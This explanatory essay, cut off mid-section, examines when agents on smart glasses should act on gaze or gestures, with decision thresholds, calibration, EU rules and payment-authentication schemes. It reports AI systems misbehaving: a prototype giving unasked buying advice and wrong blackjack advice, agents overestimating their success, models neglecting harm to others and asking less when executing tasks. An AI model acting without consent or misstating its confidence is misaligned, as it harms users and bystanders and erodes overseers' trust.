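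*Implicit input* is behaviour that a system uses as information about a person without treating it as a command. If a shopper looks at a pair of shoes and asks for the price, the agent only needs the glance to tell which of the few pairs in view they mean. If it picks the wrong pair, the shopper hears the wrong price and asks again. To order shoes based on the same glance, the agent would have to infer that the shopper wants to buy something, which pair and size they want, and that they accept a price they may not have seen. If a shopper looked at sixty pairs and wanted one, an agent that ordered every pair they looked at would be wrong 59 times.

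### Using gaze to complete a spoken request

Lee, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *GazePointAR*, describe a voice assistant that uses gaze in the first way. It runs on Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset:

1. The wearer says "Hey Glass" and asks a question.
2. If the question contains one of thirteen pronouns or similar words, such as "this", "there" or "she", the headset photographs the scene and records where the wearer is looking or pointing.
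3. Image-recognition software identifies the objects and text in the photograph. "This" might become a bottle with the name of a mango juice on it.
4. A language model answers the completed question aloud.

Looking at the bottle without asking anything has no effect. The first author wore an improved version for 20 hours over five days, asked 48 questions and got satisfactory answers to 20. Many of the others failed because the software didn't recognise the object, or because it recorded the gaze only once, just after the question, and so couldn't handle "Which is healthier, this or that?"

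A system can easily mistake looking at something for wanting it. Asked for a recommendation, the assistant suggested a cappuccino because the researcher's gaze showed an interest in it. This was counted as a successful answer, but people also look at a drink because it is at the top of the menu. In a shop, the researcher looked at a piece of clothing, said it was a bit too expensive and asked for a similar brand. The gaze correctly identified the clothing, but an agent that took it as a wish to buy would have ordered something the researcher had just ruled out.

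Gepner, Simonin and Carbonell (2007), in *Gaze as a Supplementary Modality for Interacting with Ambient Intelligence Environments*, had already proposed limiting gaze to this supporting role. They wanted people to be able to look at the object before, during or after speaking, for as long as they liked. This freedom would suit natural eye movements better than a single reading, and Lee and colleagues also recommend tracking gaze continuously. With continuous tracking, however, the headset would record many things the wearer never asks about. One participant who liked the idea raised concerns about privacy.

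In *Gazeify Then Voiceify*, Zhang, Todi and colleagues (2026) tested a way for wearers of glasses without a display to check by speech which object the glasses have selected. The wearer looks at an object and pinches or presses a button. The software groups recent gaze points by colour, distance, position and eye speed, and takes the largest group as the target. The glasses then describe the object aloud, including its position relative to nearby objects, and the wearer can correct the choice in ordinary speech.

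Gaze alone picked the right object in 53% of trials, and spoken corrections fixed 58% of the remaining errors. The overall success rate was therefore about

$$0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.58 \approx 80\%$$

The researchers chose to include small objects and cluttered scenes, so the rate could be higher in easier conditions. A bigger weakness is that the spoken descriptions tended to be wrong or ambiguous when similar objects were close together, which is when the wearer most needs them. For example, "I've selected the black shoes" doesn't help much when the shelf holds three black pairs.

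### Offering help unasked

Other systems try to work out what the wearer needs before the wearer asks. *AI for Service* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach AI4Service and presents Alpha-Service, a prototype for camera glasses. The prototype uses video from the glasses and doesn't track the eyes. A small model watches the video for moments when the wearer might want help, and a larger one then describes the scene. A language model chooses what help to offer, searches the web if necessary, and gives its advice aloud.

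In one demonstration, the small model had instructions to look for moments when the wearer picked up clothing or stopped to examine it. Eighteen seconds into the video, the wearer was holding a dark sweater or hoodie, and the system advised that it was "worth buying". The system didn't place an order, but the wearer had no chance to decline the advice before hearing it.

The advice can also be bad. In a blackjack demonstration, the player had 15 points. The system recommended taking another card if the dealer's visible card was between 2 and 6, and stopping if it was 7 or higher. Standard strategy is the opposite. The player still made the decision, but following the advice could have cost them money.

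Wen and colleagues present only case studies, which don't show how often the system would interrupt someone during a normal day. They acknowledge that people may feel uncomfortable with help they didn't ask for or come to depend on it, and recommend letting users correct the system or switch it off.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intention-Aware Semantic Agent Communications for AI Glasses*, use guesses about the wearer's task more modestly, to reduce the amount of data the glasses send. From time to time, the glasses send a small image to a server, where a model guesses whether the wearer wants to read text, study a document or understand a scene. The glasses then send only what that task seems to need, such as the text or the part of the picture that contains objects.

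In a simulation, the system completed 86.7% of tasks when it guessed from the image alone and 93.3% when it could also draw on stored commands. It also completed 93.3% with spoken instructions, which needed about a third as much data as guessing with stored commands. The stored commands were realistic examples the researchers sampled at random, so the result doesn't show how well the system would predict a real wearer's wishes. In one example, the instruction was to observe a person in black clothing, but the model guessed from the image alone that the wearer was interested in the pedestrian crossing.

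A wrong guess here mostly leads to a worse answer. In a separate test, the system correctly answered 78% of questions about documents when the glasses sent the whole image, and 44% when they sent only the text. But sending an image is also an action the wearer can't undo, and the image may show a bystander or a private letter.

| System | What starts it | What it does | Does the person approve? |
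|---|---|---|---|
| GazePointAR | "Hey Glass" and a question | Answers the question | They asked for the answer, but can't check the object first |
| Gazeify Then Voiceify | A look with a pinch or button press | Selects an object and describes it | They can correct the choice afterwards |
| Alpha-Service | In the demonstrations, the software's judgement that help would be useful | Gives spoken advice | Not before it speaks |
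| Intention-aware glasses | A periodic camera image, or a spoken command | Chooses which image data to send | For guessed tasks, the paper describes no approval step |

### Should an agent act on what it thinks someone wants?

The best argument for letting an agent act unasked is that people can't ask about things they haven't noticed. A museum visitor may not know that an object has an interesting history, and a pedestrian may not see a hazard. Asking also takes effort and can be awkward. The researcher who wore GazePointAR felt self-conscious speaking to it in quiet places such as libraries and hospitals.

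The benefit could be greatest for people who find it hard to speak or move, since every request they don't have to make saves them real effort. Gepner and colleagues point out that people busy with another activity face similar difficulties. But someone who finds it hard to ask for something may also find it hard to cancel it, so a wrong guess could be worse for them than for other people.

The main objection is that looking at something doesn't mean wanting it. People look at things because they dislike them, fear them or want to compare them with something else. Software that recognises deliberate looks doesn't solve this, because shoppers also look on purpose at things they don't buy.

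Gepner and colleagues explain that eye movements also depend partly on what stands out in the scene. A bright sign can therefore attract the eyes of someone who wants nothing from the shop. If agents bought whatever people looked at, shops would have a strong reason to make their displays more eye-catching, and shoppers couldn't protect themselves just by deciding not to look.

People might also start to avoid looking at expensive clothes, or at a medicine they would rather not discuss, in case the agent drew conclusions. This worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. The closest evidence comes from GazePointAR. After more than fifteen minutes of use, the researcher's eyes got tired from resting on objects so that the system would understand. In the laboratory, a participant knew that they had to fix their gaze on an equation but wasn't sure which part to look at.

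These people were trying to make their gaze readable, which is different from trying to hide what interests them. Wearers might equally forget about the eye tracker after a day. Researchers could test this by comparing where people look in a shop when an agent acts on their gaze and when it doesn't.

### Suggestions and reversible preparation

An agent can keep much of the benefit of guessing if it only makes suggestions or prepares steps that are easy to undo. In the shoe example, it could check the price and whether the right size is in stock, then mention this if the person asks. A wrong guess then wouldn't leave the person with shoes they didn't want.

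This addresses the risk of unwanted purchases well, but unasked help can still do harm. Yuan and colleagues warn that it can interrupt people and expose sensitive information. If the agent mentions a pregnancy test aloud, for example, a friend nearby could overhear. Suggestions can also influence people, especially when the agent goes beyond facts such as the price and says that something is worth buying.

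Some preparation is also harder to undo than it looks. A draft message that stays on the wearer's device affects nobody else. But a retailer can learn from a search on its website that someone is interested, and reserving the last pair of shoes keeps another customer from buying them. If someone else would have learned or lost something even if the wearer never responded, the agent has done more than prepare.

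People can also give permission in advance. Someone might tell the agent, "Let me know if any shoes I look at are on sale." The agent is then carrying out a request, and it uses the person's gaze only to identify the shoes. This is much easier to justify than guessing what someone wants from a glance alone. But people may forget what they have agreed to, so the agent should make these permissions easy to review and cancel.

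### What the data may reveal

An agent that acts only on commands may still collect sensitive data. A record of where someone looks gives clues to what interests them, and blinks can indicate fatigue. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists many uses of emotion recognition, including detecting depression or autism, monitoring students' attention and employees' boredom, and targeting advertisements. The list covers emotion recognition in general, which can also draw on voices or brain signals.

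It shows what people try to infer but not how well they succeed. The AI Act cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. Inferring that a wearer is depressed could reveal something they had chosen to keep private or, if the inference is wrong, lead others to treat them as ill.

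### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. According to the European Commission, this data can come from eye tracking as well as faces, voices and gestures. Detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy does. Physical states such as pain and fatigue aren't emotions under the Act, so a system may warn a tired driver.

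| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties for emotion recognition outside the ban | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition outside the ban | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk requirements were also due to start on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union postponed them in an amending law signed in July 2026. Systems already on the market by December 2027 will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

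The ban would therefore stop an employer from using smart glasses to infer whether staff are bored, but not a shop from inferring whether its customers are pleased. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the similar example of a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the ban may still break other laws, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

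The ban's effect on gaze control at work is less clear. The article mentions only emotions, but the European Commission interprets it as covering intentions too. Taken literally, that interpretation could include software that uses a worker's eye movements to predict whether they mean to press a virtual button. The ban probably isn't meant for such software, since the Commission's examples involve things like an employee's anger or a student who is about to become violent. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the courts have the final say. A headset that only detects a pinch is less likely to fall under the ban, because the Act excludes the mere detection of gestures.

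## How certain must an agent be before it acts?

How certain an agent must be depends on how much harm a wrong action does compared with the benefit of a right one. If a wrong purchase loses the user 99 times what a right one gains them, the agent must be more than 99% sure before it buys. A detector that wrongly detects a purchase command once an hour falls far short of that for somebody who buys one thing a day, because about 94% of the commands it detects would be false.

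### The threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the person gave a command, given everything the agent has observed. Acting on a real command gains $G$, acting without one loses $L$, and ignoring the signal counts as zero. On average, acting is worth

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The *authorization threshold* for an action is how certain the agent must be before it acts. The threshold is 50% when a mistake does as much harm as a correct action does good, 90% when the harm is nine times the good, and 99% when it is 99 times the good.

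$G$ has to include the harm of ignoring a real command. When someone raises a hand to stop a machine, that harm could be an injury, while a needless stop may waste only a minute's work. If $G$ is 99 times $L$, the agent should stop the machine whenever $p$ is above 1%. A signal that justifies stopping a machine can therefore be far too doubtful to justify starting it.

Decision theorists knew this rule long before AI agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to software that guesses what its user wants. The test system, LookOut, analysed each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for them to review.

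Horvitz also let the values change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when someone is concentrating on other work, because unwanted help is then worse, and falls when someone is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help is worse. Similarly, a menu that opens by mistake is a nuisance to someone sitting on a sofa but could endanger someone riding a bicycle.

Doctors face the same three options. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats above the upper one. An agent's equivalent of the test is to ask the user.

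### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a question costs the user $c$ in time and attention, and the answer is always right. The agent then acts only on real commands, so asking is worth $pG - c$. This gives two conditions:

- Asking beats ignoring the signal when $pG > c$.
- Asking beats acting at once when $(1-p)L > c$.

The agent should therefore ask when $p$ lies between $c/G$ and $1 - c/L$. If $c/G$ is larger, asking is never the best option and the original threshold applies. The values in this table are invented.

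| Action | $G$ | $L$ | $c$ | Ask when $p$ is | Act when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a price | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | never | 1% |
| Put an item in the basket | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2–98% | 98% |
| Buy the item | 1 | 99 | 0.02 | 2–99.98% | 99.98% |
| Stop a machine | 99 | 1 | 5 | never | 1% |

If the agent can ask the user a quick question, it should be 99.98% certain before buying without asking, rather than 99%. Showing the wrong price bothers the user less than a question would, so the agent should show the price without asking. With the machine, asking is itself risky, because the machine keeps moving while the person answers.

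*Value of Information* (2026) sets out a general measure of a question's worth to an AI agent, which is how much better the agent expects to do after hearing the answer than by deciding now, minus the burden of asking. If no answer would change what the agent does, the question is worthless, however uncertain the agent is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared an assistant built on this principle with several alternatives, including one that chose questions for how much they reduced uncertainty. The assistant built on this principle completed more tasks and asked fewer questions.

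A fixed $c$ is a simplification, since the tenth question in an hour is surely more annoying than the first. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) deals with this by giving the agent a budget for questions and interruptions as well as a penalty for each.

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) derives a slightly different formula for the upper threshold in voice agents, $1 - c/(G+L)$. It assumes that the person wanted something from the agent, so asking a question can correct a misheard request and still earn $G$. With $G = 1$ and $c = 0.3$, an action with $L = 1$ needs 85% certainty under this formula and 70% under the simpler one. At $L = 10$, both give about 97%. The paper's formula suits a pinch that was meant as a command but could refer to either of two items on a display, while the simpler one suits a pinch that may only have been the person picking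 up salt.

They also tested a separate decision step, software that weighed the evidence and the risk before each action, on recordings from smart glasses. On its own, an audio language model acted on 41% of the recordings in which the speech wasn't meant for the assistant. With the software, this fell to 8%. The software asked a question about a third of the time. The share of real requests served fell from 88% to 85% if every question got a useful answer, and to 79% if one in five didn't.

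### One purchase a day, one error an hour

Suppose a detector catches 99% of commands and makes one error an hour over 16 waking hours. That is better than the roughly four an hour measured for the cycling glasses. Suppose also that every error triggers a purchase and the user intends one purchase a day. The probability that a detected purchase was intended is then

$$p = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 16} \approx 6\%$$

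If the user instead gave five intended commands an hour, or 80 a day, it would be

$$p = \frac{79.2}{79.2 + 16} \approx 83\%$$

The detector is the same in both cases. Only the base rate has changed.

Catching every command instead of 99% of them would barely change the 6%, but halving the false alarms would raise it to 11%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Because break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful such software can be.

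Assuming that every error causes a purchase is pessimistic. If a purchase were possible during only a tenth of the errors, $p$ would rise to 38%. Restricting when a gesture can buy anything therefore helps a lot, but 38% is still far below 99%.

Asking the user to confirm could make the detector worth using. If only 6% of detections are deliberate, the agent would ask about 17 questions a day, 16 of them unnecessary. With $c = 0.02$ and perfect answers, the questions would subtract 0.34 a day from the 0.99 gained through purchases. If each question subtracted more than about 6% of the gain from a correct purchase, the agent would do better to ignore the gesture.

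But answers aren't perfect, particularly if the user confirms with another body movement that the agent has to detect. Bayes' rule shows how good the confirmation has to be. In terms of odds (the probability that the user intended the purchase divided by the probability that they didn't),

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{confirmed} \mid \text{intended})}{P(\text{confirmed} \mid \text{not intended})}$$

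The odds before are 0.99 to 16, and a threshold of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The fraction on the right must therefore be at least

$$\frac{99}{0.99/16} = 1{,}600$$

The agent must be 1,600 times as likely to register a confirmation when the user intended the purchase as when they didn't. If it registers one for 95% of intended purchases, it can register one for at most 0.95/1,600 of unintended purchases, or about 6 in 10,000.

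Even that is only the break-even point. Over a year, the agent would make about 343 right purchases and 3.5 wrong ones, and the wrong ones would cancel out the gain from the right ones. Nothing would be left to make up for the questions, so a worthwhile system has to do better than 6 in 10,000.

Testers would need about 5,000 unintended prompts without a single false confirmation to be 95% confident that the true rate of false confirmations was below 6 in 10,000. One wearer would take more than ten months to produce that many prompts. A hundred wearers could do it in under a week, but their average can obscure one person whose habitual nod triggers the detector every day.

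The agent could also ask twice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a robot that misreads one answer in ten and a user who slightly prefers a quick result, and finds that the robot should ask for confirmation once before acting. The calculation assumes that the two misreadings are independent, which is optimistic if the same noisy room or tired user causes both.

### Combining two channels

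Suppose the agent requires both a nod and a pinch to confirm a purchase, and each detector wrongly accepts 1 in 100 unintended prompts. The chance that both err is

$$P(\text{both err}) = P(\text{first errs}) \times P(\text{second errs} \mid \text{first errs})$$

If the two detectors' errors are independent, the chance that both trigger falsely is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is below the limit of 6 in 10,000. But if a fifth of the first detector's errors also trigger the second, the chance is 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. That is 20 times as many errors and more than three times the limit. Requiring both channels to agree would also miss more real confirmations than using either alone.

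Two signals can share a cause. Someone chatting over dinner may nod at a friend while picking up bread, and a cyclist who hits a pothole may jerk their head and tighten their grip. Two sensors on one pair of glasses may also slip at the same moment.

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption on programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes 27 versions of a program that people at two universities prepared independently from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected. Two sensors on one moving body probably make overlapping mistakes too, since even teams working separately do.

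The same problem arises if one language model checks another's judgement of what the wearer meant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

Developers should count how often both channels err together instead of multiplying their separate error rates, which assumes the errors are independent. Counting is practical for a rate like 1 in 500, but very rare errors take far more trials to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the error rates life-critical systems require.

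Latif and colleagues point out that an action is right only if the words were meant for the agent, the speaker may give that order and the agent has understood it. The chance that all three hold can't exceed the chance of the least certain one. If each is 95% likely, the chance of all three is about 86% if they are independent and at most 95% if they aren't. This limits how much an agent that reads the body can gain from more sensors that measure the same thing. A second camera on the hand can make the agent more certain that the fingers pinched, but it may add nothing about whether the pinch was meant for the agent.

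### Scores that aren't probabilities

All of these calculations need a real probability for $p$, but detectors usually provide a score, which may not be one. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the detector is right, so that about 70 of every 100 decisions with a score of 0.7 are correct. Small gaps matter at a threshold of 99%, because a detector that is right 95% of the time makes five times as many errors as the threshold allows.

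The gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy is often large. *Evaluating Classifier Confidence for Surface EMG Pattern Recognition* (Furui, 2023) used four public datasets to test software that recognises arm and hand movements from muscle signals. The average gap was 10 to 17 percentage points for a deep neural network and 1 to 8 points for a statistical model designed around how muscle signals vary. The gaps would probably be larger in everyday use, since the tests included only the kinds of movement the software had trained on.

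Agents also tend to overestimate their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar overconfidence, but concluded that confidence scores are still useful for ranking cases by certainty. Developers can then use labelled examples to convert each score into a probability.

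That correction may fail when the device moves to a new setting, because a change in the base rate of commands is enough to make it inaccurate. Suppose half the movements in a laboratory test were commands, and a certain score correctly meant a 99% chance that a movement was a command, or odds of 99 to 1. At home, where 16 similar movements occur for every command, the same score means odds of 99 to 16, or about 86%.

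*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) shows how sensitive a cost-based rule can be to calibration. A language model judged ten times whether an instruction to a robot was clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The software then executed the instruction, asked for clarification or refused, depending on which option had the lowest expected loss. In two of six set-ups, a version that relied only on these votes never carried out a clear instruction, because after calibration even a unanimous vote fell short of the threshold for executing.

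Derner's full method also used graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk, which solved this. After calibration on household instructions, it executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions, including some for robots in new settings. This is encouraging, though the true rate of executing unsafe instructions could still be about 2%. The instructions were typed, so the test did not involve determining whether the person was addressing the robot.

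### Losses that are hard to price or fall on others

A flight's refund terms give a rough price for a wrong booking, but nothing comparable exists for a message that ends a friendship. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often an agent should stop for confirmation, counts only time and leaves for future work money, emotional harm and risk. Derner assigns numbers to mistakes, such as 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 1 for asking a needless question, but describes them as preferences, not estimates.

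If $L$ is 100 times $G$, the agent can be wrong at most about 1% of the time, and if $L$ is 1,000 times $G$, at most about 0.1%. Without a rough estimate of which ratio is closer, we can't set the detector's maximum error rate to within a factor of ten.

LookOut let users directly set the certainty thresholds for asking and for acting, without first rating how good or bad each outcome would be. Horvitz notes that choosing a threshold still implies a view about those outcomes. A user who lets an agent send messages at 95% certainty has in effect decided that a wrong message is no more than 19 times as bad as a right one is good. Explaining this to users might well change their minds.

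Many small gains can also outweigh a tiny chance of disaster in an average. *Proactive Service Agents* therefore adds a separate limit on the probability of a severe loss, which no expected gain can override. This is sensible for an agent that moves machines, but the limit depends on accurate estimates of very small probabilities, which are the hardest to calibrate.

The person who benefits from an action may not be the one harmed by a mistake. If an agent sends a private photo to the wrong contact, the person in the photo may lose more than the user. An agent that counts only its user's losses will set its certainty threshold too low. Letting the user choose the threshold has a similar problem, because the user bears only part of the risk.

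Language models don't seem to correct for this by themselves. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of short scenarios that differed in one respect. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. Making its result visible to other people changed the rate by anywhere from −17 to +2 points, which Pochampally describes as almost no effect. Each comparison used only three families of scenarios, so the models may do better in untested situations.

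### What a fixed rule offers instead

A designer can avoid much of this by requiring confirmation for certain actions, such as every payment, however strong the signal is. The agent then doesn't need an accurate $p$ to decide whether to ask, and the user knows in advance what will happen. The formula often leads to the same decision. In the invented example, an agent should buy without asking only if it is more than 99.98% certain, and no body detector described so far comes close to that.

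Latif and colleagues found the same in a simulation in which a wrong high-risk action lost ten times what a right action gained. Always asking for confirmation before high-risk actions had the best average result of the policies they tried, slightly ahead of a policy that calculated a threshold from calibrated probabilities. When they made high-risk actions rarer or raised the penalty for asking, more flexible policies did better.

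Agents are better at following a stated rule than at judging for themselves. In Pochampally's tests, three models applied explicit written policies with 97% to 100% accuracy. Without such rules, the ten models agreed with the majority of three human judges in 51% to 73% of scenarios, though the judges were unanimous in only about half. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A rule about payments is therefore safest in software that the model can't bypass.

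A fixed confirmation rule produces many needless questions. It asks about a bus ticket the user buys every morning as well as about a flight, and people who see the same question every day may start to approve it by habit. The designer must also decide which actions need confirmation, which is a cruder way of judging the losses a mistake could cause. A rule that required confirmation for every movement of a machine would need an exception for stopping it.

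## What proof of intent should consequential actions require?

Before an agent spends money, sends a message or moves a machine, it should show the person exactly what it is about to do and wait for an approval that people rarely give by accident. Payment systems and dangerous machines already work roughly like this. Their rules are meant to prevent theft, malware attacks and injuries rather than misread glances, so an agent can use some of them directly but has to adapt others.

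### A button that software can't press

A look and a pinch are enough to select something on a Vision Pro, but to confirm an Apple Pay purchase, the wearer has to double-press the button on top of the headset when prompted. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* explains that the company uses this button because it has a physical connection to the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. The connection bypasses the operating system, so even malicious software that controls the whole operating system can't imitate the press.

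A pinch has no such protection. Software determines from camera images whether the fingers touched, so compromised software could report a pinch that never happened. A false pinch does little harm if it only opens a menu.

Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices*, a commentary from 2021, explains why a face scan can't replace the physical button on an iPhone. Anyone who can see the purchase prompt is already looking at the phone, so the scan could approve a purchase before they had decided to make it, which is the Midas touch problem again. An on-screen button wouldn't fully solve this, because malware might fake the tap.

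Apple describes the double press as a defence against software, but it should also prevent accidental approvals. The user must press a control on the headset twice, and the presses count as approval only in response to a prompt, so a cook pinching salt can't trigger it. Nobody seems to have published how often people approve a payment this way by accident, but it is probably far less often than with any gesture detector described so far.

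A genuine press still doesn't prove that the wearer read the price.

### Touching, identifying and agreeing

W3C's *Web Authentication* standard (WebAuthn), which lets people sign in to websites with a passkey instead of a password, distinguishes pressing from agreeing. It defines three terms that are also useful for agents.

| Term | What the person does | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| User presence | Usually touches the device | Somebody is there and interacting with it |
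| User verification | Enters a PIN or scans a fingerprint, for example | That person is allowed to use the device |
| User consent | Reads, understands and agrees to the request | They want this particular thing to happen |

A device can check that a user is present and verify the user, but it can't confirm consent because no button or fingerprint reader detects whether somebody understood a prompt. The standard therefore treats a physical gesture only as an indication of consent. Verification by PIN also can't distinguish between two people who know the same PIN.

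By these definitions, a pinch is at best a weak test of presence. An iris scan can verify who is wearing a headset, but it can't distinguish a wearer who wants to buy something from one who is only looking.

WebAuthn also ties each approval to one website. The device includes the site's address in the data it signs, so a fake site can't pass the approval on to the real one. Agents could handle other approvals the same way. If someone approves an email to Sara, the agent shouldn't be able to use that approval to write to anyone else.

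### Tying approval to an amount and a payee

European payment rules already do this for money. Strong customer authentication asks the payer for two kinds of proof out of three: something they know, something they have, and something they are, such as a PIN, a phone or a fingerprint. For remote electronic payments, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* adds a requirement called dynamic linking:

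1. The payment provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. It generates a code that is specific to both.
3. It accepts the payment only if the code matches the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the information on the payer's display from tampering. A secure button alone can't guarantee that the payer saw the real price when they pressed it.

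Under dynamic linking, if someone approved a flight for €140 and the price rose to €165 while the agent was filling in the form, the approval would be void and the agent would have to ask again. The rules also allow one approval for a batch of payments if it specifies the total and the payees. An agent buying ingredients from three shops could ask once, but it couldn't add a fourth shop later.

A prompt to confirm a purchase should show more than the amount and payee, because the right shop could charge the right price for shoes in the wrong size. If the agent worked out what "these" meant from a glance, the prompt should include the model and size, since those are the details the agent is most likely to have guessed.

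Small payments are exempt from strong authentication. The European Banking Authority's answer *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS* lists the limits.

| Type of payment | Limit per payment | Limit on earlier payments since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless | €50 | €150 |
| Small remote payment | €30 | €100 |
| Remote payment that the provider judges low-risk | €100, €250 or €500 | None listed |

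Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a provider can limit small remote payments made without strong authentication to either a total of €100 or five payments. Both limits apply only to previous payments, so one more payment is allowed after either limit is reached. Someone who has already spent €100 can spend another €30, for a total of €130. If the provider counts payments instead, six payments of €30 can total €180.

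Suppose a gesture detector makes one false €30 purchase an hour. Under the counting rule, it could make six before the provider had to ask for authentication. The exemption limits the damage, which fits the threshold formula (a smaller loss justifies weaker evidence), but it doesn't prevent any of the six mistakes. It removes the need to authenticate, but the payer must still consent to each payment, so an agent can't treat a €20 purchase as approved just because the bank won't ask for a PIN.

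### When an agent starts the payment

The EU is replacing these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, but the regulation isn't law yet. It will require authentication methods that don't depend solely on a smartphone, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

Under the new text, a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), such as a subscription payment, can go through without fresh authentication. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent can't use this route for something its user asked for. A customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment. The exception also requires the customer to have given the merchant permission, whereas people usually give it to their agent. They could still give the merchant standing permission, normally by authenticating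 once at the start.

This is one practitioner's reading, and regulators may disagree, but it follows the text closely. It assumes that the customer asked for something. If a pair of glasses misreads a glance as a request, neither the customer nor the merchant has started the payment in any ordinary sense, and the text as Berryman describes it has no obvious category for such a payment.

There seems to be no payment rule written specifically for smart glasses. For purchases made by agents, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorized. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to share that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Royal Bank of Canada is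 stricter and won't let outside agents directly into its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026).

A shared record of what the user authorized would help in disputes, but if the agent misread a pinch, the record could repeat the misreading. The record would be much more useful if it also included the prompt the user saw and the action they took to approve it.

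The Council of the EU (2026) compromise text also requires more than authentication. Before a payment goes through, the payer's provider has to check it for signs of fraud, including behaviour that is unusual for that customer. These checks might catch an accidental purchase if it is strange enough. But the refund for failed monitoring covers fraud, which doesn't include a purchase made because glasses misread their owner.

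### Machines that move only while someone holds the control

Payment rules cover approval at a single moment, but machine safety has to account for what happens afterwards, because a person who was clear of the blade when they pressed "start" may not be clear two seconds later.

A *hold-to-run* control works like the held actions described earlier. The machine moves only while the operator keeps the control pressed, so it also stops if they faint or run away.

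A *two-hand control*, common on presses, works only when the operator uses both hands at once. This keeps the operator's hands out of the machine and makes the control hard to trigger by accident. The stricter types in the international standard ISO 13851 require the operator to press both buttons within half a second of each other and to release both before starting again. This prevents the operator from taping one button down and running the machine with one hand. The control protects only the operator, because a colleague can still reach in.

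People who program industrial robots from close by often carry a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. It stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. The designers assumed that people would make involuntary movements at the worst moment and made those movements stop the robot. Agents that read the body could follow this principle more often.

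A half-closed pinch could serve as a hold-to-run control for a robot arm. Its most common fault, the tracking errors reported in *PinchCatcher*, would make the arm stop too often, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. It would be worse if the software kept detecting a pinch after the hand had opened, because the arm would keep moving, and an ordinary headset is not guaranteed to prevent that.

Detection also takes time. If an arm moves at speed $v$, the distance it travels after the person lets go is at most

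$$d = v \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Suppose an arm moves at 25 centimetres a second and needs 0.2 seconds to stop. If the user stops it by releasing a button, and the release registers in 0.02 seconds, the arm travels up to 5.5 centimetres after the release. If the user stops it with a gesture, and the detector waits half a second to be sure, the arm travels up to 17.5 centimetres. The wait prevents false activations but makes stopping more dangerous, so a designer should use it only for starting.

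### What people wanted to check in daily use

The best evidence about which actions people want to approve comes from a system commanded by voice. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected Meta's camera glasses to an AI model that receives video and audio from the glasses, and to an agent that can browse the web, send messages and control devices.

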